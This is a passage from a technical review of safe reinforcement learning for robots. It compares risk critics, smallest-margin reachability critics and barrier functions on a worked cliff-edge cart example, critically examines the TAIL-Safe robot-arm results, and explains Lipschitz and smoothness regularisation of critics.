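where $d_i$ is the distance from $s$ to the $i$th of its ten nearest neighbours in the memory, after a random projection to fewer dimensions, and $\xi=0.001$. The weight on this extra cost increases when the critic has been underestimating and decreases when it has been overestimating. It also fades as training goes on, so that the critic can converge to the real cost.

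On four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, each run with six random seeds, MICE exceeded the cost limit less than earlier methods did and earned similar or better rewards. Its cost estimates were close to the true costs. On the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. However, the limit was a total cost of 25 per episode, so an agent could stay within it and still enter unsafe states. Adding the same constant to every cost worked worse than MICE, so it evidently matters where the extra cost is added. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Training two critics and using the higher estimate reduced the bias but did not remove it.

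The extra cost also gives the critic some slope outside the failure set, but it measures how closely a state resembles past failures, not whether the agent can still avoid a new one. A cart standing still at $x=1$ is closer to the states beyond the edge than a cart at $x=6$, $v=4$, yet the first is safe and the second is doomed. Bellman backups partly correct this because the doomed cart soon incurs the costs of the states that follow.

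Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, make the opposite criticism, that risk critics rate safe states as dangerous. In the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, the critic estimates the risk of continuing with the task policy, which performs poorly early in training. For example, a cart policy that never brakes harder than 0.5 goes over the edge from $x=10$, $v=4$. Even a perfectly accurate critic of this policy will assign a high risk to that state, although full braking would save the cart. The robot then avoids such states and never learns to handle them.

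Zhang and colleagues instead measure the risk under the recovery policy, which they train only to avoid failure. If that policy is as safe as possible, only doomed states (which they call "dead-ends") and actions that lead into them score high, so the boundary excludes no state from which the robot could still escape. In one simulated navigation task, their controller earned an average reward of 14.1 and violated the safety constraint in 3.5% of test episodes, compared with 1.2 and 7.8% for the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues. In a similar task with a car, it again earned more reward (15.4 against 1.8) but had more violations (9.1% against 4.3%). This may be because a boundary at the last possible moment leaves no room for errors in the critic or the recovery policy.

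The two complaints are compatible. Gao and colleagues compare the critic's estimate with the true cost of the current policy, while Zhang and colleagues compare the current policy's risk with the lowest risk achievable. For the half-braking policy at $x=10$, $v=4$, the true failure probability is 1 and the lowest achievable is 0, so an estimate of 0.7 would be too low by the first standard and too high by the second.

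### A step or a slope

With both errors removed, the critic gives the exact probability of failure under the safest possible policy. In a deterministic world, that policy either avoids failure or doesn't, so the probability is 0 in every recoverable state and 1 in every doomed one. Even this critic therefore can't distinguish a recoverable state that is close to doomed from one that is far from it.

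The alternative is to record how close the robot will come to failure. Let $m(s)$ be the margin, a signed measure of how far a state is from failure that is negative inside the failure set. For the cart it is simply $x$. A smallest-margin critic estimates the lowest margin the robot will ever have from now on if it acts as safely as it can:

$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\,m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$. The lowest margin from now on is either the present one or the lowest one still to come, whichever is smaller. Control theorists call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. If $V(s)\ge0$, the robot can avoid failure forever, so these states make up the largest control-invariant set without failures. For a cart rolling towards the edge, full braking is the safest choice, and $V = x - v^2/2$.

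The table compares the measures at $v=4$. The discounted version of the failure probability uses $\gamma=0.95$ and ten steps per unit of time.

| Distance $x$ | State | Optimal failure probability | Same, discounted | Smallest future margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | doomed | 1 | 0.34 | −2 |
| 7.9 | doomed | 1 | 0.16 | −0.1 |
| 8.1 | recoverable | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | recoverable | 0 | 0 | 2 |
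| 20 | recoverable | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The failure probability jumps at $x=8$ and is constant on either side. Discounting gives it a slope among the doomed states, where the cart can only delay its fall, but leaves it flat among the recoverable states, where a slope could help. The smallest future margin has a slope of 1 in $x$ throughout.

The same contrast holds for actions. At $x=10$, $v=4$, suppose the cart brakes at either 0.2 or 1 for one step and at full strength after that. The failure probability is 0 either way, but the smallest future margin is 1.68 with the weaker braking and 2.00 with the stronger, so the critic's slope is about 0.4 per unit of braking. A run-time corrector could follow this slope well before the cart was close to doomed. The failure probability would give the corrector no slope to follow until a single step determined whether the cart stopped or fell.

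So a critic can be flat because of the label it is trained on, as well as because the goal is far away. If a critic had learned the optimal failure probability perfectly, its output would be flat across the recoverable states even with a closer goal or a higher $\gamma$.

Real risk critics are rarely such clean steps, because an imperfect policy and a noisy world spread the step out slightly. If the cart's stopping distance at $v=4$ varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the failure probability is 50% at $x=8$, about 2% at $x=9$ and 0.003% at $x=10$. A critic is unlikely to learn the small differences beyond $x=9$ accurately.

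A step is not a drawback for a supervisor that only decides when to hand over to a recovery policy, because the supervisor needs to know where the step is and a slope would add little. Zhang and colleagues derive a threshold for this decision. If every doomed state leads to failure within $H$ steps, the optimal discounted risk is at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ in doomed states and 0 in safe ones, and a threshold of $\gamma^H$ on the risk of each action keeps the robot out of the doomed states. For a cart that never exceeds a speed of 4, $H$ is 40 and the threshold is about 0.13 with $\gamma=0.95$. The longer a failure can take to arrive, the lower the threshold has to be, so the concern of So and colleagues about distant failures applies here too.

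The slope of the smallest future margin is also informative only under certain conditions. The negative values in the table assume that the cart keeps moving past the edge as though the ground continued, as it would in a simulator or beyond a painted line. If the episode ends at the edge, every doomed state scores close to 0 and the critic is nearly flat there as well. This matters little for doomed carts, which can't be saved, but it makes the boundary harder to locate. The method also needs a measured distance to failure, whereas a risk critic needs only a record of whether failure occurred. Bharadhwaj and colleagues left smallest-margin critics out of their comparison because such critics require knowledge of where the unsafe states are.

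### Discounting moves the boundary

The smallest-margin equation is awkward to solve by trial and error. With an ordinary discounted critic, each Bellman backup shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated backups converge to the same answer from any starting point. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the smallest-margin backup is not a contraction of this kind. For example, a critic that returns −20 for every state satisfies the equation as long as no margin is below −20, so further backups leave it unchanged.

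Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,m(s) + \gamma\min\Bigl\{\,m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

Every backup now mixes in some of the present margin, which ties the estimates to real measurements and makes the backup a contraction. But dangers further ahead count for less, so the critic underestimates them. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

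On the cart the effect is easy to calculate. The value is still $x$ minus a quantity that depends only on the speed, so the slope in $x$ is still 1, but the boundary moves. At $v=4$ and ten steps per unit of time:

| $\gamma$ | Distance at which the value is 0 | Value at $x=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.999 | 7.89 | −1.89 |
| 0.99 | 6.99 | −0.99 |
| 0.95 | 4.37 | +1.63 |

With $\gamma=0.95$, the critic rates the cart at $x=6$ as comfortably safe although it is doomed. An engineer could raise the safety threshold above 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 1.01 corrects the boundary at $v=4$, but a cart at $v=1$ would then have to stay 1.49 units from the edge, about three times the 0.5 units it needs to stop. This happens because the error grows with speed and a single threshold must cover the worst case.

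Two later proposals are meant to keep the boundary exact. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier discounted versions obtained a contraction by changing the meaning of the value function. The paper's discounted backup leaves the zero boundary in place, and its results agreed closely with conventional solutions in numerical tests.

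Castellano and colleagues give up the discount and the margin altogether. Their critic $b(s,a)$ can only be 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe):

$$b(s,a) = I(s) + \bigl(1-I(s)\bigr)\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

This is the risk critic's equation with $\gamma=1$ and the safest next action, in a deterministic world. It isn't a contraction either and can have many solutions, but Castellano and colleagues prove that every solution except the one labelling all states unsafe describes a control-invariant set without failures. In these solutions, no state labelled unsafe can reach the safe set. That rules out the half-braking set $x\ge v^2$ on the cart, because a cart at $x=10$, $v=4$ is outside the set but can enter it by braking.

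Castellano and colleagues' algorithm starts from a set of states and actions known to be safe, so that it doesn't settle on labelling everything unsafe. It then relabels its recorded transitions and retrains the network until the labels agree. They tested it on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques. It caused fewer failures in training than the critic of Fisac and colleagues, and after training it had an almost perfect safety record while choosing at random among all the actions it rated safe. The critic of Fisac and colleagues matched that record only with thresholds that ruled out many more actions. It was run with $\gamma=0.9999$, which would move the boundary in the cart example by only about 0.01, so the discount alone may not explain the difference. Castellano and colleagues' critic has, by design, no slope for a corrector to follow.

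### When the margin itself comes from labels

Some failures have no obvious distance. A robot that lifts an open bag may spill the contents, and nobody can easily say how many centimetres a given camera image is from a spill. Engineers instead label images as failed or not, train a classifier on them and use its output as the margin. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, show that this brings the step back. The classifier's output is close to its upper limit in nearly all safe states and close to its lower limit in failed ones, so the smallest future margin is nearly always one of two numbers. They demonstrated this on a simulated car with an exact model of its motion. With the classifier as the margin, all the actions they sampled received similarly high scores. With a smooth margin, about half of them scored as less safe. (Smoothing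 the classifier during its training is one remedy.)

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, measured how much a better slope helps in a planning problem. A simulated robot arm with seven joints has to reach a target without hitting a cylindrical obstacle. The planner adjusts $z$, a compressed description of the arm's position, in small steps to move the arm towards the target. In the original version, a classifier estimates the probability of collision, and the planner follows a weighted sum of the slopes for reaching the target and for avoiding collision. The classifier's slope is almost zero far from the obstacle and abrupt close to it, so the planner tends to get stuck.

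Ravula and Ramesh replaced the classifier with a barrier function $B(z)$, a learned score that should be at least 1 in safe positions and at most −1 in collisions, with no upper or lower limit. The planner first takes a step that ignores the obstacle, then checks whether

$$B(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,B(z_k),$$

which allows the arm to lose at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining safety in one step. If the check fails, the planner corrects the step by moving uphill along the slope of $B$. This is a run-time corrector of the same kind as one that follows a critic slope.

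With a single fixed obstacle and $\alpha=0.2$, the planner succeeded in 75.6% of 500 trials. The classifier's best result across 35 settings was 63.6%, which is 12 percentage points lower, or about four standard errors. With $\alpha=0$, which forbids any loss of safety, the planner corrected 91% of its steps and succeeded in only 46.8% of trials. With $\alpha=1$, it reached the target 99% of the time but often hit the obstacle on the way. When the obstacle could be in any of four places, the best success rate was 83.8%.

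The comparison does not isolate the effect of the slope. The barrier function also learned from sequences of movements as well as single positions, and the planner applied it as a separate correction instead of adding it to the other objective. Training stops rewarding higher scores once a safe position's score reaches 1, so the barrier function may not have a useful slope far from the obstacle.

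With obstacles of random size and position, success fell to 33.0% at best. The original classifier-based planner, with its own settings, managed 70.5% on random scenarios, reversing the earlier ranking. Ravula and Ramesh say that movements from 15,000 training scenarios were too few to learn the barrier function accurately now that it had 11 inputs. They add that those movements came from a planner that ignored obstacles, so the corrected planner reached positions unlike the ones in the training data. Many of these positions were unsafe, with the average value of $B$ at −0.28 before correction.

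In such positions the condition requires only a small improvement at each step. If $B=-0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the next value need only be −0.475, and at that rate halving the deficit takes about 14 steps. This is far too slow, because a plan fails if the arm touches the obstacle at any step. A barrier function of this kind is meant to keep a robot inside the safe set and does little to bring it back.

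The weak condition is probably not the main cause, though. A larger $\alpha$ requires a faster return, and $\alpha=1$ requires $B\ge0$ at the next step, yet success stayed between about 28% and 31% for every $\alpha$ from 0.10 to 1. Larger values also loosen the condition in safe positions, and the planner limits the size of each correction, so the two effects are hard to separate. An inaccurate barrier function would explain the result at every setting, because a corrector that follows a wrong slope fails whatever the value of $\alpha$. Ravula and Ramesh suggest retraining the barrier function on the positions that the corrected planner visits.

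## Flat critics and failed recovery in one robot experiment

A corrector that follows a critic's slope should fail where the critic is flat. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, tested this on a robot arm by measuring the critic's slope and the corrector's success rate. With an ordinary critic, the mean slope was 0.036 and the corrector recovered from 20% of unsafe starts. Training the critic to be steeper raised the mean slope to 0.802, and the corrector then recovered from all of them. Flat critics and failed recovery clearly went together, but the size of the slope explains less of the difference in recovery than it appears to.

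### The policy, the scores and the targets

The arm's policy was trained by imitation learning, without a reward, on 45 demonstrations per task in which a person moved the arm by hand. In one task the arm picks a particular candy from a cluttered table, and in the other it puts an object into a bowl. The policy receives images from a camera on the wrist and sends 20 commands per second. When Ahmed and Begum moved the objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30°, the policy succeeded in only 20–25% of attempts.

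Collecting failures for the critic on a real arm is risky, so Ahmed and Begum reconstructed the table in simulation from 100 photographs. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. They ran the policy in the simulation about 500 times per task with displaced objects and noisy actions, and about 40% of the attempts failed.

Three scores between 0 and 1 describe each moment of an attempt. Visibility is high when the object is near the centre of the camera image. Recognisability is high when the policy's internal representation of the image resembles those from the demonstrations. Graspability measures how closely the gripper, after the proposed action, would match a good grasp. A small network combines them into

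$$h(s,a)=\sum_i w_i(s)\,s_i(s,a)-\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a learned threshold and $h$ serves as the margin. The weights $w_i$ depend on the state because the gripper inevitably hides the object as it closes.

With the learned weights, the combined score correctly classified all 152 successful attempts and 116 of 118 failed ones. With equal weights, it classified every attempt as a failure. This contrast exaggerates the benefit of learning the weights. The equal-weight score still ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in 93.5% of pairs, so a better threshold would have corrected many of the errors. The weighting network's training set also contained 152 successes and 118 failures, so the score was probably tested on the same attempts used to train the network.

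The critic's targets run backwards from the end of each attempt:

$$y_t=\min\{h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\,y_{t+1}\},\qquad y_T=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if the task succeeded}\\-1&\text{if it failed,}\end{cases}$$

with $\gamma=0.99$. This is a smallest-margin critic for one fixed policy, with the outcome added as a final margin. Sixty steps before a failure, the target is at most −0.55, however good the three scores were at the time. Sixty steps before a success, it is at most 0.55. The target is negative if the attempt failed, or if $h$ was below 0 at that step or a later one. In either case, the state may still be recoverable.

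During a good attempt, the critic's output seems to depend mainly on how much time is left. In two examples that Ahmed and Begum plot, its score for the demonstrated action rises over ten steps from 0.29 to 0.32 and from 0.31 to 0.34. Discounting alone predicts an increase of 11%, close to the rise of about 10% in each example.

These targets do little to give the critic a slope with respect to the action. The policy always proposes the same action in a given state, so apart from the added noise, the training data contain one action per state, and a network can predict the targets well from the state alone. If this is why the critic was flat, it would have been flat even one step from failure, and neither a distant reward nor a yes-or-no label caused the flatness.

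### The bounded hill

Ahmed and Begum supply the missing comparisons between actions with an extra loss:

$$L_{\text{hill}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\bigl\{0,\ Q(s,a)-(1-\alpha\lVert a-a^*\rVert)\bigr\}\right].$$

Here $a^*$ is the action taken at state $s$ in a successful attempt, and $a$ is a copy of it with random noise of up to 0.1 in each component. The loss puts a ceiling on the score that is 1 at $a^*$ and falls by $\alpha$ per unit of distance from it. The ordinary targets keep the score high at $a^*$ while the ceiling lowers it farther away, which should produce a hill that peaks at $a^*$. The hill loss has a weight of 0.1 relative to the ordinary regression loss, so that it changes the slopes without moving the boundary at $Q=0$ much.

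This formula may not have produced the steep slopes. The demonstrated actions in the plotted examples score about 0.3, far below the ceiling of 1. The action has eight components, so the noisy copies are at most $0.1\sqrt8\approx0.28$ away from $a^*$. The ceiling falls to 0.3 within that distance only if $\alpha$ is above about 2.5, and Ahmed and Begum don't give its value. In an appendix, they describe the shaping differently, as a penalty on flat regions where the critic is negative. That penalty would act directly on the states where the corrector has to work.

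They also limit the critic's Lipschitz constant to 2.5 with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Without a limit, the slope could change erratically between actions and make the arm's corrections jerky. The steepest change they measured in 10,000 samples was 2.31.

When the policy proposes an action with a negative score, the corrector repeats

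$$a\leftarrow a+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_aQ(s,a)}{\lVert\nabla_aQ(s,a)\rVert}$$

until the score reaches 0, clipping the action to the arm's limits. On the robot, $\eta=0.05$ and the corrector stops after ten updates at most. It needed 2.3 on average. Dividing by the length of the slope makes every update exactly $\eta$ long, so a weak slope does not shorten the step.

### Does the slope explain the recoveries?

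For the main comparison, Ahmed and Begum took 200 unsafe starts from the candy task and allowed up to 200 updates with step size $\eta=0.2$. Each update should raise the score by roughly the step size times the slope. The table adds this gain and the number of updates it predicts if every start is 0.32 below the boundary. This depth is implied by two updates with the steepest critic.

| Critic | Recovered | Mean slope | Gain per update | Predicted updates | Reported updates |
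|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 20% | 0.036 | 0.007 | 45 | 170 |
| With Lipschitz limit | 35% | 0.041 | 0.008 | 39 | 67 |
| With limit and hill | 100% | 0.802 | 0.160 | 2 | 2 |

The prediction fits the broad pattern, since a critic about 20 times as steep needs far fewer updates, but it fails for the two flat critics. Their slopes differ by only 14%, yet one needed two and a half times as many updates as the other. The starts may have had different depths under the different critics, but the prediction would still be wrong. No target is below −1, and at the mean slope even the critic without constraints would climb from −1 to 0 in 139 updates. All 200 starts should therefore have recovered within the limit, but 80% did not.

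The average slope may hide large differences between states. Without the shaping, 12% of unsafe states lay on plateaus where recovery would stall, according to an appendix. That is too few to explain failure rates of 65% and 80%.

A better explanation is that the slope often pointed the wrong way. An average of 170 updates of length 0.2 adds up to a path 34 units long. If each of the eight components of the action ranges from −1 to 1, the longest straight line through that range is only 5.7 units, so the corrector must have wandered back and forth or pushed against the arm's limits. Even the successful recoveries were far from direct, since the average seems to cover only those. If failures counted as 200 updates each, the average for the critic with the Lipschitz limit would be at least 130 instead of 67.

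The corrector normalises its updates, which also suggests that errors in the critic's slope matter more than the slope's size, as with distant rewards. Dividing the steepest critic's output by 20 would reduce its mean slope to 0.04, about the same as that of the flat critics, but would not change the boundary at $Q=0$ or any direction of ascent. The corrector would therefore take exactly the same two steps.

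Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Beyond Convexity*, studied normalised steps of this kind for minimising a function. They proved that such steps cross plateaus reliably if the slope, however small, always points to the correct side. The method can diverge when each slope is estimated from too few random samples. Averaging more samples fixes this, but it would not help a corrector whose critic is wrong, because a trained critic gives the same wrong slope every time the corrector returns to the same action.

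Steps can also be too long for a weak slope. Ahmed and Begum prove that an update improves the score if the step size $\eta$ is less than $2g/L$, where $g$ is the length of the slope and $L$ is the critic's Lipschitz constant. With $L=2.5$, this bound is 0.64 for the mean slope of the steepest critic and 0.033 for the mean slope of the critic with only the Lipschitz limit. The test used a step size of 0.2 for both. The flatter critic might have done better with shorter steps, so a fair comparison would use the best step size for each critic.

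The proof has a gap because it requires a limit on how fast the critic's slope changes, while the Lipschitz condition limits only the slope itself. Hazan and colleagues define these as separate properties. For example, a ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 and a wavelength of 0.025 has slopes of up to 2.5, which the Lipschitz limit allows, but an update of 0.05 would cross two whole waves and gain nothing. The critic's activation functions are smooth, so a proof should be possible with a different and probably larger constant, which would make the safe step size even smaller.

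The comparison shows that the shaping made the corrector work in this test, but not that the shaping would work without the Lipschitz limit, because Ahmed and Begum added the two in sequence and never tried the shaping alone. They attribute the flat landscape to sparse rewards, although $h$ gives a score at every step. Since they count updates to a single action, "recovery" here appears to mean that the action's score reached 0, which doesn't establish whether the arm then completed its task.

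### Where the hill leads

A critic whose values differ sharply between actions helps only if it gives the highest value to the right action. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, warned against penalising actions merely because no demonstration contains them. A robot that has left its usual route may need such an action to get back.

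They penalise unfamiliar states instead. They perturb a demonstrated state $s$ to get a nearby state $\tilde s$, and train the value function so that $V(\tilde s)$ is close to $V(s)-\lambda\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert$. The controller considers candidate actions near the one that plain imitation would choose, uses a second network to predict the state that follows each, and picks the action whose predicted state has the highest value.

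With 100 demonstrations, this raised success on a simulated pick-and-place task from 66.8% to 75.7%, and on a pushing task from 37.3% to 44.0%. Without the perturbed states, success was 48.5% on pick-and-place and 29.3% on pushing, lower than for plain imitation. The method needs an accurate prediction of the next state. Luo and colleagues' supporting proof also assumes that every state near the demonstrations has an action that leads back towards them, which excludes the doomed states around a cliff edge.

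The hill loss penalises unfamiliar actions only at states from successful attempts, where the demonstrated action is known to work. Unsafe states have no demonstrated action, so the network has to extrapolate. Suppose that in a successful attempt the cart on the cliff top braked at 0.3 when it was at $x=10$, $v=2$. The hill loss then lowers the scores of both weaker and harder braking at that state. At $x=10$, $v=4$ the cart needs to brake at 0.8 or more, but if the network carries the hill over unchanged, the peak is still at 0.3 and the corrector will reduce the braking. This danger may have been small in the candy task, because an object that has moved by a few centimetres probably calls for an action close to the demonstrated one.

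### Good detection with useless slopes

For comparison, Ahmed and Begum also trained a barrier function with the same kind of network and the same Lipschitz limit, but only to classify recorded steps as safe or unsafe. It detected unsafe steps very well, with an AUROC of 0.987, meaning it ranked a random safe step above a random unsafe one in 98.7% of pairs. Yet 97.4% of its slopes in the unsafe region were below 0.01, and only 6.9% of corrections using it succeeded. For the TAIL-Safe critic, 1.1% of the slopes were that small and every correction succeeded.

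This is strong evidence that accurate detection does not guarantee a useful slope. It is weaker evidence about how much better the TAIL-Safe critic is at recovery, because Ahmed and Begum count a correction as successful when that same critic scores the resulting action above 0. TAIL-Safe's corrector climbs the critic until it reaches 0, so this measure almost guarantees its 100% success rate. The barrier's corrector climbs a different function, and any disagreement between the two functions counts against the barrier, even if the action would have worked. Ravula and Ramesh avoided this problem by checking every plan in a separate geometric simulator.

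The labels for individual steps also complicate the detection figures. In the set of 270 attempts, 18,844 steps are labeled unsafe. Ahmed and Begum give 120 steps as the top of the range for their tasks. If no attempt is longer than that, the 118 failed attempts contain at most 14,160 steps, so thousands of the steps labeled unsafe must come from successful attempts. A high AUROC therefore does not measure only how well a method predicts failure.

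The momentary score $h$ and the critic detected unsafe steps equally well, with an AUROC of 0.999 for both. But on steps where $h$ was positive and the attempt later failed, the critic, which looks ahead, separated good attempts from bad ones much better. The gap between their average scores was 0.93 standard deviations for the critic and 0.29 for $h$. Disagreement among five copies of the policy, a common warning sign, was nearly useless (AUROC 0.525) because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

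A real-robot experiment by Nakamura and colleagues gives more independent support, since they judged success by what happened to the objects. Their arm had to lift an open bag of candies without spilling any. The corrector sampled thousands of actions and, among those the critic rated safe enough, chose the one closest to the policy's proposal. In 60 trials from three starting arrangements, a critic built on an ordinary classifier prevented all spills, but the arm completed the lift in only 38% and stalled in the rest. With a smoothed classifier, there were still no spills and the arm succeeded in 80%. This corrector compares scores without computing a slope, but it too needs a critic that distinguishes between actions.

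### Results on the robot and outside the training range

Ahmed and Begum report that with TAIL-Safe, the real arm's success rate rose from 25.0% to 100% on the candy task and from 20.0% to 100% on the bowl task, with 50 attempts per condition. In simulation, with 200 attempts per condition, success rates rose from 20.0% and 23.3% to 100%. Attempts with TAIL-Safe were also shorter, averaging 74–81 steps compared with 92–95. Fifty successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 94%, which would still be a very large improvement.

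Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. A success rate of 25.0% in 50 attempts would mean 12.5 successes, and 23.3% of 200 would mean 46.6. In the simulated candy task, the corrector intervened an average of 0.63 times per attempt, so at least 37% of attempts had no intervention, and all of those succeeded. An attempt without interventions should go as it would without TAIL-Safe, yet the unprotected policy succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Something other than the corrections probably differed between the two conditions, such as the difficulty of the starts.

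On the project page, Ahmed and Begum qualify the perfect score, saying that the protected policy completed the task in "every recoverable episode" after a person had pushed or steered the arm off course. If they decided which episodes were recoverable only after seeing the outcomes, the 100% would mean little.

The warning time is also unclear. The main text gives an average of 410 milliseconds, or about eight control steps, but an appendix gives 23 milliseconds, less than half a step. The arm can still change course with eight steps' warning, but with half a step it could hardly do more than alter one command.

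*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same laboratory. It used the slope of a hand-built safety score, based on visibility and recognisability, to correct a Franka arm, the same make as in the later work. For one of its two policies, success on the real arm rose from 50–62% to 82–87%. The tasks and policies differed between the two studies, so comparing them does not measure what the learned critic added, but these results make about 85% seem a more cautious expectation for a new task than 100%.

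Both TAIL-Safe tasks involve rigid objects on a table, and the simulation is least reliable when the gripper touches something. Ahmed and Begum found that the simulation had predicted success in 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. The critic learned from that simulation, so it is probably too optimistic near contact.

The method stops working when conditions go well beyond the training range. If an object is more than 5 cm or 30° from its usual position, the critic receives unfamiliar images and its predictions become unreliable. If the arm is in a very unusual position, the corrector may have no region of safe actions to climb towards. In the extreme scenes on the project page, the critic's score fell below 0, a correct warning, before the policy completed an unsafe action. Ahmed and Begum do not report that the arm completed its task in any of these scenes.

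## Lipschitz and smoothness regularisation

A critic that jumps between two flat levels gives a corrector almost no slope to follow, so one remedy is to smooth the jump. Regularisation adds a term or constraint to training that favours certain functions, here those whose output changes gradually. Engineers usually smooth policies, to stop robots from shaking, but some smooth critics or margins. Smoothing can spread a jump into a slope wide enough to be useful, but it can't make a flat region steep, and a smoother policy may be worse at the abrupt actions that recovery sometimes requires.

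### What a Lipschitz constant limits

A function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous if some number $L$ satisfies

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. Wherever $f$ has a gradient, the gradient's length is at most $L$, a fact that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, use to smooth a critic. This is the global definition. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, works with a local one, in which the inequality has to hold only between inputs in the same neighbourhood, and each neighbourhood can have its own constant.

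For the cart on the cliff top, the smallest future margin is $V=x-v^2/2$, whose slope with respect to speed is $-v$. If the cart has no top speed, this slope is unbounded and $V$ has no global Lipschitz constant. The gradient's norm is at most $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ for speeds up to 1 and at most $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$ for speeds up to 4. A single limit for all speeds up to 4 would have to be at least 4.1, which hardly constrains the critic at low speeds.

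A limit on how fast the gradient changes is a separate condition:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\rVert\le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

The cart's $V$ satisfies the smoothness condition with $C=1$ at all speeds, although it has no global Lipschitz constant. A ramp between two level stretches is Lipschitz continuous but not smooth, because its slope drops to zero abruptly at each end. For a corrector, $L$ limits how much one step can change the score, while $C$ determines how well the slope at the start of a step approximates the slope at the end.

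A constant function satisfies both conditions with $L=C=0$, so neither requires a function to be steep. When Ahmed and Begum limited their critic's Lipschitz constant to 2.5 without adding the hill loss, the critic's mean slope stayed near 0.04.

Limiting the critic's slope can, however, spread a jump over a wider band. A critic that rises from −1 in unsafe states to +1 in safe ones, with a slope of at most $L$, needs a band at least $2/L$ wide, which is 0.8 units for $L=2.5$. If the cart's critic can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the step at $x=8$, $v=4$ becomes a ramp at least 4 units wide, for example from $x=6$ to $x=10$. The critic then has a slope at $x=9$ but can still be as flat as before at $x=20$.

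The ramp makes the critic less accurate near the boundary, where it can no longer match the labels. The ramp's width depends on the data. If the closest safe and unsafe examples were 4 units apart, a limit of 0.5 would let the critic fit both only with a straight ramp across the whole gap. A looser limit would allow flat stretches within the gap, and a tighter one would make an exact fit impossible.

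Limiting the overall slope of a critic $Q(s,a)$ may also fail to help a corrector, which can change only the action. The critic can meet the limit by rising gradually from state to state while ignoring the action, which would leave the corrector with no slope to follow.

### How engineers impose smoothness

Spectral normalisation, which Ahmed and Begum used, builds the limit into the network by dividing each layer's weight matrix $W$ by $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. If the activation functions never have a slope above 1, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying its output by 2.5 raises the limit to 2.5. The limit holds even for inputs unlike any in the training data. But it is the same everywhere, so it can't be strict on a straight road and loose at a cliff edge.

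A gradient penalty is an extra term in the training loss and acts only at the inputs that the algorithm samples. Chen and colleagues train their critic to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\bigl(V(s)-\bar R\bigr)^2+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_sV(s)\rVert_1^2\right],$$

where $\bar R$ is an estimate of the return and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every slope adds to this loss, however small, so where the returns give the critic little reason to vary, the penalty favours a flat one. Their critic scores states only and has no slope with respect to the action.

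Other gradient penalties leave small slopes alone. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, smooth the policy of a humanoid robot (this is a different Nakamura from the one behind the candy-bag experiment). Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the robot's observations. If the limit $K$ is the same in all directions, their penalty is

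$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\bigl\{0,\ \sigma(J)^2-K^2\bigr\}^2\right],$$

which is zero as long as the policy's sensitivity stays below $K$. It extends an earlier method, LCP (Lipschitz-constrained policies), which penalises the length of $\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

The simplest approach avoids derivatives and compares actions in nearby states. An earlier method called CAPS, which Kobayashi uses as a baseline, adds

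$$\frac{\lambda_T}{2}\lVert\mu(s)-\mu(s')\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_S}{2}\lVert\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\rVert^2$$

to the policy's loss. Here $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state and $\tilde s$ is a copy of $s$ with random noise. The first term discourages changes over time, and the second discourages sensitivity to small errors in the observed state.

### A ramp from yes-or-no labels

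Nakamura and colleagues' method, LatentCBF, smooths the margin to remove the jump that an ordinary classifier learns from yes-or-no labels. A learned model compresses each view from the robot's cameras into a list of numbers, $z$. LatentCBF borrows a penalty from Wasserstein GANs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce imitations and a second to tell them from real examples. If the second network gives every example a probability near 0 or 1, its output is flat and the first has no slope to learn from. The Wasserstein version prevents this by controlling the second network's slope.

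For a margin $m(z)$, the borrowed loss is

$$\lambda_w\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{failed}}[m(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[m(z)]\Bigr)+\lambda_g\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\lVert\nabla m(\hat z)\rVert-\beta\bigr)^2\right],$$

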